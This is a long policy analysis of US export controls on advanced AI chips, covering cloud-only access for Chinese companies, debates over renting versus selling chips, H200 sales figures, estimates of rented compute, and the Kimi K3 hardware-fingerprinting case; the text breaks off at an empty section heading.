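# Cloud-only access to advanced AI chips: misuse, leverage and where data centers stand

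## Chips, cloud computing and export controls

Cloud-only access is a policy in which a state that leads in advanced AI chips refuses to sell them to a rival but lets the rival's companies rent the chips' computing power, or compute, over the internet. These chips are the processors that do the calculations behind AI models. They stay in a data center that someone else runs, and the customer sends in data and software and gets back results.

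US policy toward China has been close to cloud-only access. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers but not rentals, and Chinese companies then rented such chips in third countries. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 limits this access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

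Supporters of renting out chips instead of selling them argue that the company running the data center might notice misuse and stop it, and that a customer who depends on rented compute has something to lose in a crisis. A related dispute is whether large AI data centers should be located only in allied countries. Both questions depend on who holds the chips, who holds the models made on them, and whose law applies.

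### What an AI chip does

An AI model's arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times. An ordinary processor works through varied instructions quickly, a few at a time, while an AI chip applies the same instruction to thousands of numbers at once. The University of Illinois' *AI Hardware*, a course text, compares this to a room full of cooks who all carry out each step as one person calls it out. This method is very good for a banquet but useless for a restaurant where every table orders something different.

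*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped a total of roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. The American company Nvidia designed about half of them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips.

A large model needs more than one chip, first because of memory. The chips must hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while they run it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*. Nvidia lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the standard version of its H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nine H100s could just hold GPT-3 at that size, and three would be enough if each weight were stored in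 8 bits instead of 32.

Time is the bigger constraint. Training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations would take one H100 about 320 years, even at its peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand H100s, perfectly coordinated, would need about 12 days. Real clusters take longer because the chips sit idle while they wait for intermediate results from one another. Fast links between chips reduce this waiting, and the H100's dedicated link moves 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as the standard connection inside a server. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, a larger share than either better chips or longer training runs contributed.

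So buyers and renters alike need a large cluster of chips in one place, with a great deal of electricity. A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a hundred thousand of them draw about 100 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the site's total to roughly 200 megawatts.

Developers use such clusters for training and inference. In training, the chips process a large body of data repeatedly, adjusting the model's weights a little each time, until the developer has a finished model, which is saved as a file. In inference, the chips run each user's questions through the finished model, whose weights no longer change. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and the compute it takes grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

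### Two ways to measure compute

Chips differ so much in power that analysts measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents instead of simply counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the method: divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

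US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which applies to one chip at a time and decides whether the chip needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Speeds on a manufacturer's data sheet usually include it already. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on the precision its maker chooses to advertise, since a chip that works with numbers half as long typically gets through twice as many.

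Nvidia's H100, for example, has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main licensing threshold of 4,800. Nvidia publishes a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model. Nvidia (2022) states that sparsity doubles the speed, and BIS counts only the speed without it. The TPP is therefore half of 1,979, or 989.5, multiplied by 16. Halving the published 8-bit speed of 3,958 and multiplying by 8 gives the same result.

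Both measures count arithmetic but leave out memory and the links between chips, which is a serious omission for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of its recent findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are good for comparing the size of two stocks of chips but are a rougher guide to how many users each could serve.

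### Owning, renting and using a finished model

A company that wants advanced AI can get at the necessary compute on three levels.

| Level of access | Who holds the hardware | Who holds the model weights | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Renting chips by the hour | The operator of the data center | The customer, who can copy them out | The operator, or a government that can give it orders |
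| Using a finished model through an interface | The model's developer, or an operator it hires | The developer | The developer or its operator |

In the middle case, the operator supplies bare machines. The customer logs in from anywhere, installs its own software, loads its own data and trains whatever models it likes. It can then download the weights and run the models on other chips. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there. They planned to bring the models back to China, which didn't require moving any chips across a border.

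In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, which the government never enforced, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned cloud companies of a "substantial risk" that weights trained with their help would end up abroad, because weights are digital. A developer that sells access only through an interface avoids this risk. Its customers type in questions and receive answers, and the weights stay on the developer's machines unless the developer publishes them, as many do. Customers also get much less this way, since they cannot train a new model from scratch.

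The difference between the levels also affects statistics. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. A country's companies can likewise use far more compute than is located in that country.

### Stock and flow

A company that buys chips can run them for years, whatever the seller later decides. If it buys 10,000 H100s and runs them around the clock for four years, it gets about 350 million chip-hours. If the seller's government bans all further sales after the first year, the company can still use the remaining 260 million or so. If the company rents the chips instead and the operator ends the contract after a year, those remaining hours go to someone else.

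How long a stock of chips stays useful depends on the work it does. In a March 2025 analysis of leading chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years. For all notable models, a wider group, it was closer to two. Chips remain in service for less demanding work well after that, and Epoch AI thinks many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are still running. But an owner cut off from new supplies falls behind. The compute of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a stock that isn't added to soon makes up a much smaller share of the world's total.

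A ban on chip sales therefore works slowly, while an end to rentals takes effect at once. However, a customer that has rented chips to train a model keeps the model's weights when the rental stops. It loses the means to train its next model and, if it has no other chips, to run the one it has. A customer that rents chips for inference keeps nothing comparable, and its service stops when the contract ends.

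### Four nationalities in one rental

The phrase "Chinese access to American chips" conflates four separate facts: the customer's nationality, the operator's nationality, the country where the data center stands (the host country), and the country whose law applies to the chip wherever it is. The four are easy to distinguish in a Jakarta rental that the Wall Street Journal uncovered and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes.

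The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder is an American citizen, but US export rules treat the company as Chinese because they go by where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The operator was Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. It bought 32 server racks, each with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips (2,304 in all), for about $100 million from Aivres, a US-based server maker that had already found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat. By October 2025 the racks were at Indosat's site in Jakarta, making Indonesia the host country.

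US export rules still applied to the chips in Indonesia. The rules cover the first shipment out of the United States and any later shipment between foreign countries or transfer within one. They also cover many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because those chips are products of American technology. Indosat would have needed a US license to send the racks on to Shanghai, but INF Tech needed none to log in to them from there, and lawyers judged the deal legal. Neither company was on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations that face special license requirements. Since November 2026, the new rule has required a license to ship such chips to a company like Indosat in Indonesia, whoever the eventual customer is.

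In Jakarta the operator was Indonesian, like the host country, but operators often come from a different country than the one hosting the data center. In 2023 CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, gave the example of a data center in Virginia that belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. The export controls of the time did not stop such a center from buying advanced chips, because the chips would not be shipped to China. Each of the four positions also brings a different power. The operator can end a session in seconds. The host government can send inspectors or seize the building. The government whose export controls cover the chip can block the next shipment, but it cannot cut off access to chips already installed unless the operator or the host government cooperates.

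### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered certain advanced chips, computers that contain them, and items bound for supercomputers in China. The stated aim was to keep China from using them for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. The 2022 rule restricted chips based on both their processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips for the Chinese market with links just slow enough to pass. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. Its main category now covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP)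 of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they reached 5.92 points of TPP per square millimeter of silicon, so that sellers could not get around the limit with many small, efficient chips. The H100, at 814 square millimeters, scores about 19 on this density measure. BIS also extended the license requirements to 43 more countries. From November 17, 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, it also required a license for chips going to a company headquartered in China, even if the company's data center was elsewhere.

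All of these provisions apply when a chip is being sent to someone, because the regulations BIS works with govern goods, software and technology. BIS took the position that renting out compute is a service and so falls outside them, and it regarded the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter. There were also practical reasons to focus on shipments. The sender of a chip must check its destination, whereas CSET noted in 2023 that cloud companies had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they could access. Rentals abroad also did not seem urgent at the time. China's rules on cross-border data encouraged its companies to train at home, and CSET expected them to look overseas only if the gap between Chinese and foreign computing power widened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*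 (2026) announced that, with the rule of November 2026, the agency was "further aligning" its treatment of remote access with its controls on physical shipment.

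## The proposal to rent chips to China instead of selling them

In April 2025, the US government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. By August, Nvidia could sell the chip again if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue, a reversal that ChinaTalk's podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD* discussed that month. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) recounts that, until then, both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had argued for barring more and more sensitive products from China.

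RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared four days after President Trump announced the fee. Supporters of H20 sales said the sales brought in revenue and kept China dependent on American technology, and that a ban would only speed up China's work on its own chips. The commentary didn't dispute that these benefits were worth having, but argued that the United States could get similar ones by renting out the computing power while keeping the chips.

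### Five premises

The commentary argues that a chip, once sold, disappears into a data center "with unknown users pursuing unknown goals". The operator keeps a rented chip, and the commentary derives five advantages from that.

| Premise | Reasoning in the commentary | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can shut off access | It keeps the chips and can end the service if relations worsen or a threat appears | Leverage: how much the customer would lose, and whether Washington can give the operator orders |
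| Customers can't easily divert the compute | Passing on remote access to a forbidden user is harder than passing on a chip | Misuse: whether customers can sublet or share access unnoticed |
| The operator can check its customers | Know-your-customer rules would reveal links to the Chinese military | Misuse: whether an operator can find out who is behind an account |
| Each renewal is a negotiation | Owners replace their chips only every three to four years | Leverage: how long rental contracts run |
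| The provider earns twice | An American cloud company buys the chip, then rents it out | Location: whether the operator is American |

Long contracts weaken the premise that renewals give leverage. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute in contracts of five to seven years. These customers negotiate less often than an owner who replaces chips every three or four years. The operator could still cut them off mid-contract, but that is a different kind of threat from demanding tougher terms at renewal.

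The commentary also assumes that the operator answers to the US government, as its examples, Amazon and Microsoft, do. In the Jakarta rental the operator was Indonesian, and many other rentals to Chinese companies have been in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because Washington has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence inside the United States. If so, the oversight that makes renting attractive to the provider gives the customer a reason to rent elsewhere. A policy of renting through American operators would then need a second policy to keep Chinese companies from renting the same chips from anyone else.

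Laura Hiscott made a broader case for renting in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), written a week after the US government approved sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to China. Hiscott credits the idea to the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim and says the chips should be in the United States or closely allied countries. Operators there could watch for prohibited activities, such as training runs large enough to produce a frontier model. Some customers could use American models without receiving the weights, so they could not retrain the models to remove their safeguards.

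RAND proposed offering Chinese customers compute for a fee, while Hiscott proposes renting as an alternative to chip exports in general. Hiscott sees an advantage in the US government being able to stop China from renting at all.

### Selling, refusing both, or waiting

One argument for selling the chips is that they bring the rest of American technology with them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, put it as "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks, another adviser to President Trump, warned that China was exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek's models, and that if American products were not as easy to get, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world." Hiscott quotes both in AI Frontiers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis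 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American-designed chips will push it to develop its own more effectively, which would eventually weaken American leadership. An opponent of sales, writing in the Washington Examiner, reports that supporters also argue export controls have already failed because Chinese chips are on a par with American ones. That argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that China can be kept "addicted" to American chips, since a buyer with an equally good alternative can switch.

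Even some advocates of selling have worried about losing control of the hardware. In April 2025, when the government was restricting the H20, Krishnan said there was broad concern in both parties about what could happen to the chips "once they are physically inside" China. RAND starts from the same concern. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) takes a middle position, proposing that sales go ahead under rules designed to keep America's total compute ahead rather than to keep China's chips a generation behind.

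A second camp would refuse China both chip sales and rentals. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the present system. As Tan describes the reasoning, it makes no sense to forbid a chip while leaving its computing power on offer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes an argument about sales that also fits this position. It argues that the number of chips China can amass matters most, because more compute means better products, which bring in more revenue to fund more research. Rented chips feed that cycle as well as owned ones, hour for hour. RAND's objection that sales shrink the American lead "for little benefit" therefore applies to rentals too, unless someone limits their volume.

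Lawler's side also claims that its approach would create leverage. RAND would seek leverage by supplying compute that can later be withdrawn, while Lawler's side would withhold it and keep the option of granting access. They argue that if Chinese companies could not rent, Beijing would give more in return for permission to buy chips slightly better than its own.

The third alternative is to leave rentals alone for now and keep the option of restricting them later. Tan, who reports this view without fully endorsing it, writes that Washington "can pull this lever only once". Restricting rentals now would bring a small gain and give up a larger one later, when Chinese AI might be more threatening. China could also retaliate against restrictions, as it did in 2025 by limiting rare earth exports. Rentals from American companies may also let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers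 are doing, though Tan calls the value of that intelligence an open question.

The US government followed the third course, waiting, until November 2026, and Chinese companies rented chips largely without the customer checks that RAND wanted. Under that month's rule, many rentals require a license, but the government can still decide case by case how much to allow.

### What happened when the United States sold chips

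The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually, subject to security conditions. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

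Ten allowances of that size would come to a million chips, but on July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, so reluctance at the top of his agency does not explain the low exports.

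The main obstacle was Beijing. It made importers apply for permission case by case, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to one person cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Two other people said about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong.

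Neither government has published a total, but Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the company's revenue in the quarter before, and Nvidia gives that quarter's revenue as $96.2 billion. Sales over the two quarters were therefore at most about $3.4 billion. Prices are less certain, but going by the figures in the Hong Kong report, an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or a little under $40,000 per chip including the rest of the server. At $25,000 to $38,000 per chip, Nvidia sold no more than about 90,000 to 135,000 chips.

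Deliveries to the mainland were probably even lower. If "several" companies means three to six, they had 30,000 to 60,000 H200s in total, plus small quantities from intermediaries. The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since that many would be worth at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the two sources were wrong.

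On November 17, the day after the US government issued its new rule on rentals, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, so it should not be attributed to either government. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke more generally of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market.

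Chinese companies did not share the Chinese state's cool response. By the end of October, H200 servers on the unofficial market cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price of a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Renting gets around the state's resistance because the chips never have to clear Chinese customs. Tencent, for example, received about 10,000 H200s, but a single contract with a Japanese cloud company, which Tan dates to December 2025, was for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

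### Whether renting earns more than selling

RAND counts some of the money twice when it says renting creates "two revenue streams instead of one." When an American cloud company buys a chip and rents it to a Chinese customer, only the rent comes from abroad. The payment to Nvidia goes from one American company to another, and the cloud company has to recover it from the rent. For the United States as a whole, the right comparison is between the price a foreign buyer would pay for the chip and the total rent a foreign customer would pay, less the cost of running the chip.

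Two known deals suggest that renting chips can bring in more than selling them. Indosat's Blackwell chips in Jakarta cost about $43,000 each, including servers. Tencent's contract to rent 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips, in Japan is worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip, nearly twice as much. The comparison is rough because the chips are not identical and the prices come from different markets.

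Only part of the $37,000 difference per chip is profit, because it also has to cover the building, staff, interest on borrowed money and any time the chip sits idle. Electricity is a smaller cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about $1,400 of power a year. Hiscott's view that renting "could be more economically beneficial" is therefore plausible, though Hiscott gives no figures and the gain is much less than a second sale would bring in.

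The rent goes to whoever runs the data center. The operators in these two deals were Indonesian and Japanese, so American companies were paid for the hardware but earned nothing from the rent. For American industry, such a rental is economically the same as an export to Indonesia or Japan. The US government also collects less, because it charged 15% on H20 sales to China and 25% on H200 sales, but no such charge applied to the rentals.

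When chips are scarce, selling or renting them to China also leaves fewer for American AI companies, which Hiscott notes have faced shortages and compete with foreign buyers for supply. If an American customer would have taken the same chip at nearly the same price, renting it to a Chinese company adds very little income. Nvidia currently has little need for Chinese revenue. Its total revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and the licensed chips for China contributed about 2% of that. Revenue is therefore a weak reason to supply China at all, though it is a reason to prefer renting through American operators over selling.

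### Whether customers stay loyal

"Keeping China on American technology" can mean keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, or keeping them on American AI models. Developers may stay on CUDA because rewriting their code would take time and money. But selling them chips does little to keep them on American models, because they can use the chips to train their own. Of 103 models that Chinese developers made in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to figures that Hiscott cites in AI Frontiers. In September 2025 one family of these models, Alibaba's Qwen, overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open-source models in the world.

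Hiscott traces the mistake to an analogy with mobile networks. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's software, because the two come as one system, but an AI chip can run anyone's model. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the White House order on AI exports, has conceded that America could help pay for data centers abroad that end up running Chinese models.

CUDA creates a stronger dependence, but Chinese companies are working to reduce it. Just Security reports that DeepSeek depends on American chips for training but is adapting its software to run finished models on Chinese ones, and that Huawei is investing in technology to make CUDA work with other makers' chips. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) concludes that sales are unlikely to create a lasting dependence. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from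 China’s Globalization Playbook* makes the same prediction, arguing that China has historically opened its markets to foreign firms only until it acquired their technology, then pushed them out. The high prices for H200 servers show that Chinese companies are short of computing power, but a company that badly needs Nvidia's chips today can still be preparing to do without them.

Renting is unlikely to make customers more loyal than buying does. A renter writes the same code for the same chips, so it would have to do the same rewriting to switch, but it has less money tied up. A company that owns 10,000 H200s has a reason to keep its CUDA code for as long as the chips run, while a company that rents them can leave when its contract ends. The exception is a customer that uses a finished American model through an API. That customer depends on American AI, but it has bought a different product,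 which a Chinese company with its own models may not want.

### The effect on China's chip industry

Brookings expects a ban to strengthen Chinese chipmakers because their customers would have no alternative. By the same reasoning, both selling and renting would weaken them. The H200 sales are evidence against this reasoning. When Washington lifted its ban, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing told data centers in China to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and that officials told AI developers to use Chinese chips for inference while they considered allowing H200s for advanced research. Chinese chipmakers therefore have a guaranteed market whether or not the United States sells. A defender of Brookings could reply that three years of American controls had made Beijing distrust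 foreign supply, and that one offer in 2026 came too late to change that.

Extra demand also does little for a factory that already sells all it can make. Hiscott cites an estimate that puts Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 AI chips, far below what Chinese customers wanted. Analysts expected output to fall in 2026 unless Huawei could import more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, which US rules also restrict. Huawei did not plan to have a chip that matched the H200 before the end of 2027. While Huawei's sales are limited by supply, a ban on American chips cannot raise Chinese production much, and neither selling nor renting American chips to China can take many customers from Huawei. The effects would come later, as investors and the government decide what to build.

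Nobody has measured whether renting would slow that investment more than a ban. Rented compute meets the most urgent need for advanced chips, which could make a costly national effort seem less pressing. But renting abroad also suits a government that wants to protect its chipmakers, because Chinese companies can train their best models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Japan while data centers at home fill up with Huawei's. Beijing's insistence that most H200s stay outside the mainland fits that pattern. RAND's first premise adds to the doubt, since Beijing has more reason to pay for its own chips if Washington can easily shut off rented compute.

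## How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies probably rent about a million H100-equivalents of compute, a little over half of what they own. That is the midpoint of the most detailed public estimate, which ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Only a few deals have public chip counts, so analysts infer most of the total from partial reports.

### The reported rentals

Blackwell chips dominate the known deals. The table converts them at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, Epoch AI's approximate figure for the B200.

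| Customer | Operator and place | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 | 5,800 | Indosat paid about $100 million for the racks |
| Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 37,500 | $1.2 billion contract |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | Hardware costs over $2.5 billion |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor (Malaysia) | Perhaps 250,000 | 625,000 | Not public |
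| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Not public | Unknown | Not public |

The Oracle figure is a projection for summer 2026 by Erich Grunewald, a chip policy researcher. If the cluster reached that size, it holds about four-fifths of the compute in the table. Oracle, an American company, may therefore own most of the known compute, even though most of the known operators are foreign. The US government can regulate Oracle much more easily than Indosat or Datasection.

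According to PC Gamer, the Wall Street Journal also found that Aivres, which sold Indosat the racks in the INF Tech deal, has a Chinese connection. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged military supercomputing work.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Much less is known about rentals from data centers inside the United States, though Tan thinks they probably occur.

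Some rented chips are in China itself. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang, according to financing documents that Bloomberg obtained (summarized in Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

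The price of Moonshot's rental was 432 million yuan, or $64.8 million. If each server holds eight chips, the usual number, that comes to about $253,000 per chip, compared with $80,000 in Tencent's contract with Datasection. The two contracts may differ in length, but Bloomberg estimated that Moonshot's rate was roughly 350% above the American rate. A company would probably not pay that much if it could rent all it needed abroad. This kind of rental also gives the US government none of the advantages that RAND expected from renting, because the operator is Chinese and the chips are already in China.

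Renting abroad was becoming harder even before the US government issued its November rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners had to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. This quota would make little difference unless Chinese customers accounted for about half or more of some partners' business. After the rule, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

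### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within a week Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. He wrote in a post that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*).

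The accusation combines two acts that US law treated differently. Moonshot would have needed a license to acquire the servers, but renting the same chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a technique called distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 incorporated those answers.

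Evidence about the chips came in November from the model's weights. A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. A formula generates the numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue searched for the formula's starting points and the chip types that would reproduce the traces. K3's traces matched a chip with 152 cores, which means a GB200 or GB300, and DePue confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell chip.

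The method seems reliable. It gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. A search this large would be expected to turn up a match of about 8 standard deviations by chance, but the matches for K3 and five other Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385. Moonshot's K2.5, released in January, matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

DePue's finding supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. Moonshot could still have generated K3's starting numbers on a Blackwell and trained the model on something else, though this is unlikely. Nobody can tell from the weights where the chips were or whether Moonshot owned or rented them. Moonshot did not train K3 on servers provided under the Qingyang contract, which dates from August, a month after the model's release.

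DePue estimates that K3's final training run used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with an outer range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. DePue multiplies the number of weights active at each step by the amount of training text and by six to get the approximate number of operations, then divides by the speed of a chip running at 35% of its peak. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed 2,048.

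INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta would therefore be about enough for a run like K3's. Tan wrote in May that the chips could fine-tune frontier models but were orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That may be true of the largest American models, but it doesn't fit DePue's estimate for K3. Besides the final run, a developer needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts. Even so, 2,500 Blackwells are about 0.6% of a million H100-equivalents, so a policy that merely reduced the total China rents could leave enough for one company to train a strong model.

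DePue's results for Alibaba are harder to interpret. The newest Qwen models that DePue could examine match Hopper chips, not Blackwells. Alibaba may be renting mostly older chips in Southeast Asia, or it may use Blackwells for inference and for models whose weights it has not published.

A few days after Kratsios's post, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese AI companies reach Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were compiling one list of countries where black markets move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use them remotely. Enforcement officials did not usually map remote access, which was legal. K3 prompted the review because it came so close to the best American models despite the ban on selling Blackwells to China. Stanciuc also writes that K3 showed Chinese companies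 could reach those chips legally. The Jakarta rental had already shown this, and nobody has established publicly that Moonshot trained K3 on rented chips.

### The upper and lower bounds

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the AI chips sold worldwide minus those that Chinese customers could not have rented.

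| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold from 2022 through 2025 | 20 million |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Subtract compute that cloud companies set aside for American frontier labs | 11 million |
| Subtract part of the chips held by Nvidia's remaining customers | 9 million |

King counts frontier labs' data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because chips take at least three to six months to install and test after a sale.

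The 9 million is an estimate of the compute available for rent to anyone. Chinese companies could use all of it only if no other business in the world rented any. King thinks it is far too high an estimate of Chinese use and that the true number is probably around 670,000, if press reports are accurate.

The lower bound of 670,000 is the sum of Chinese companies' rentals from various cloud providers, as reported by journalists. It probably depends heavily on ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, which would account for 625,000 H100-equivalents at its projected size, while the other deals with known chip counts total only about 133,000. The lower bound could therefore be too high if Oracle built less than expected, even though reporters have presumably missed other deals.

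### Counting all of China's compute

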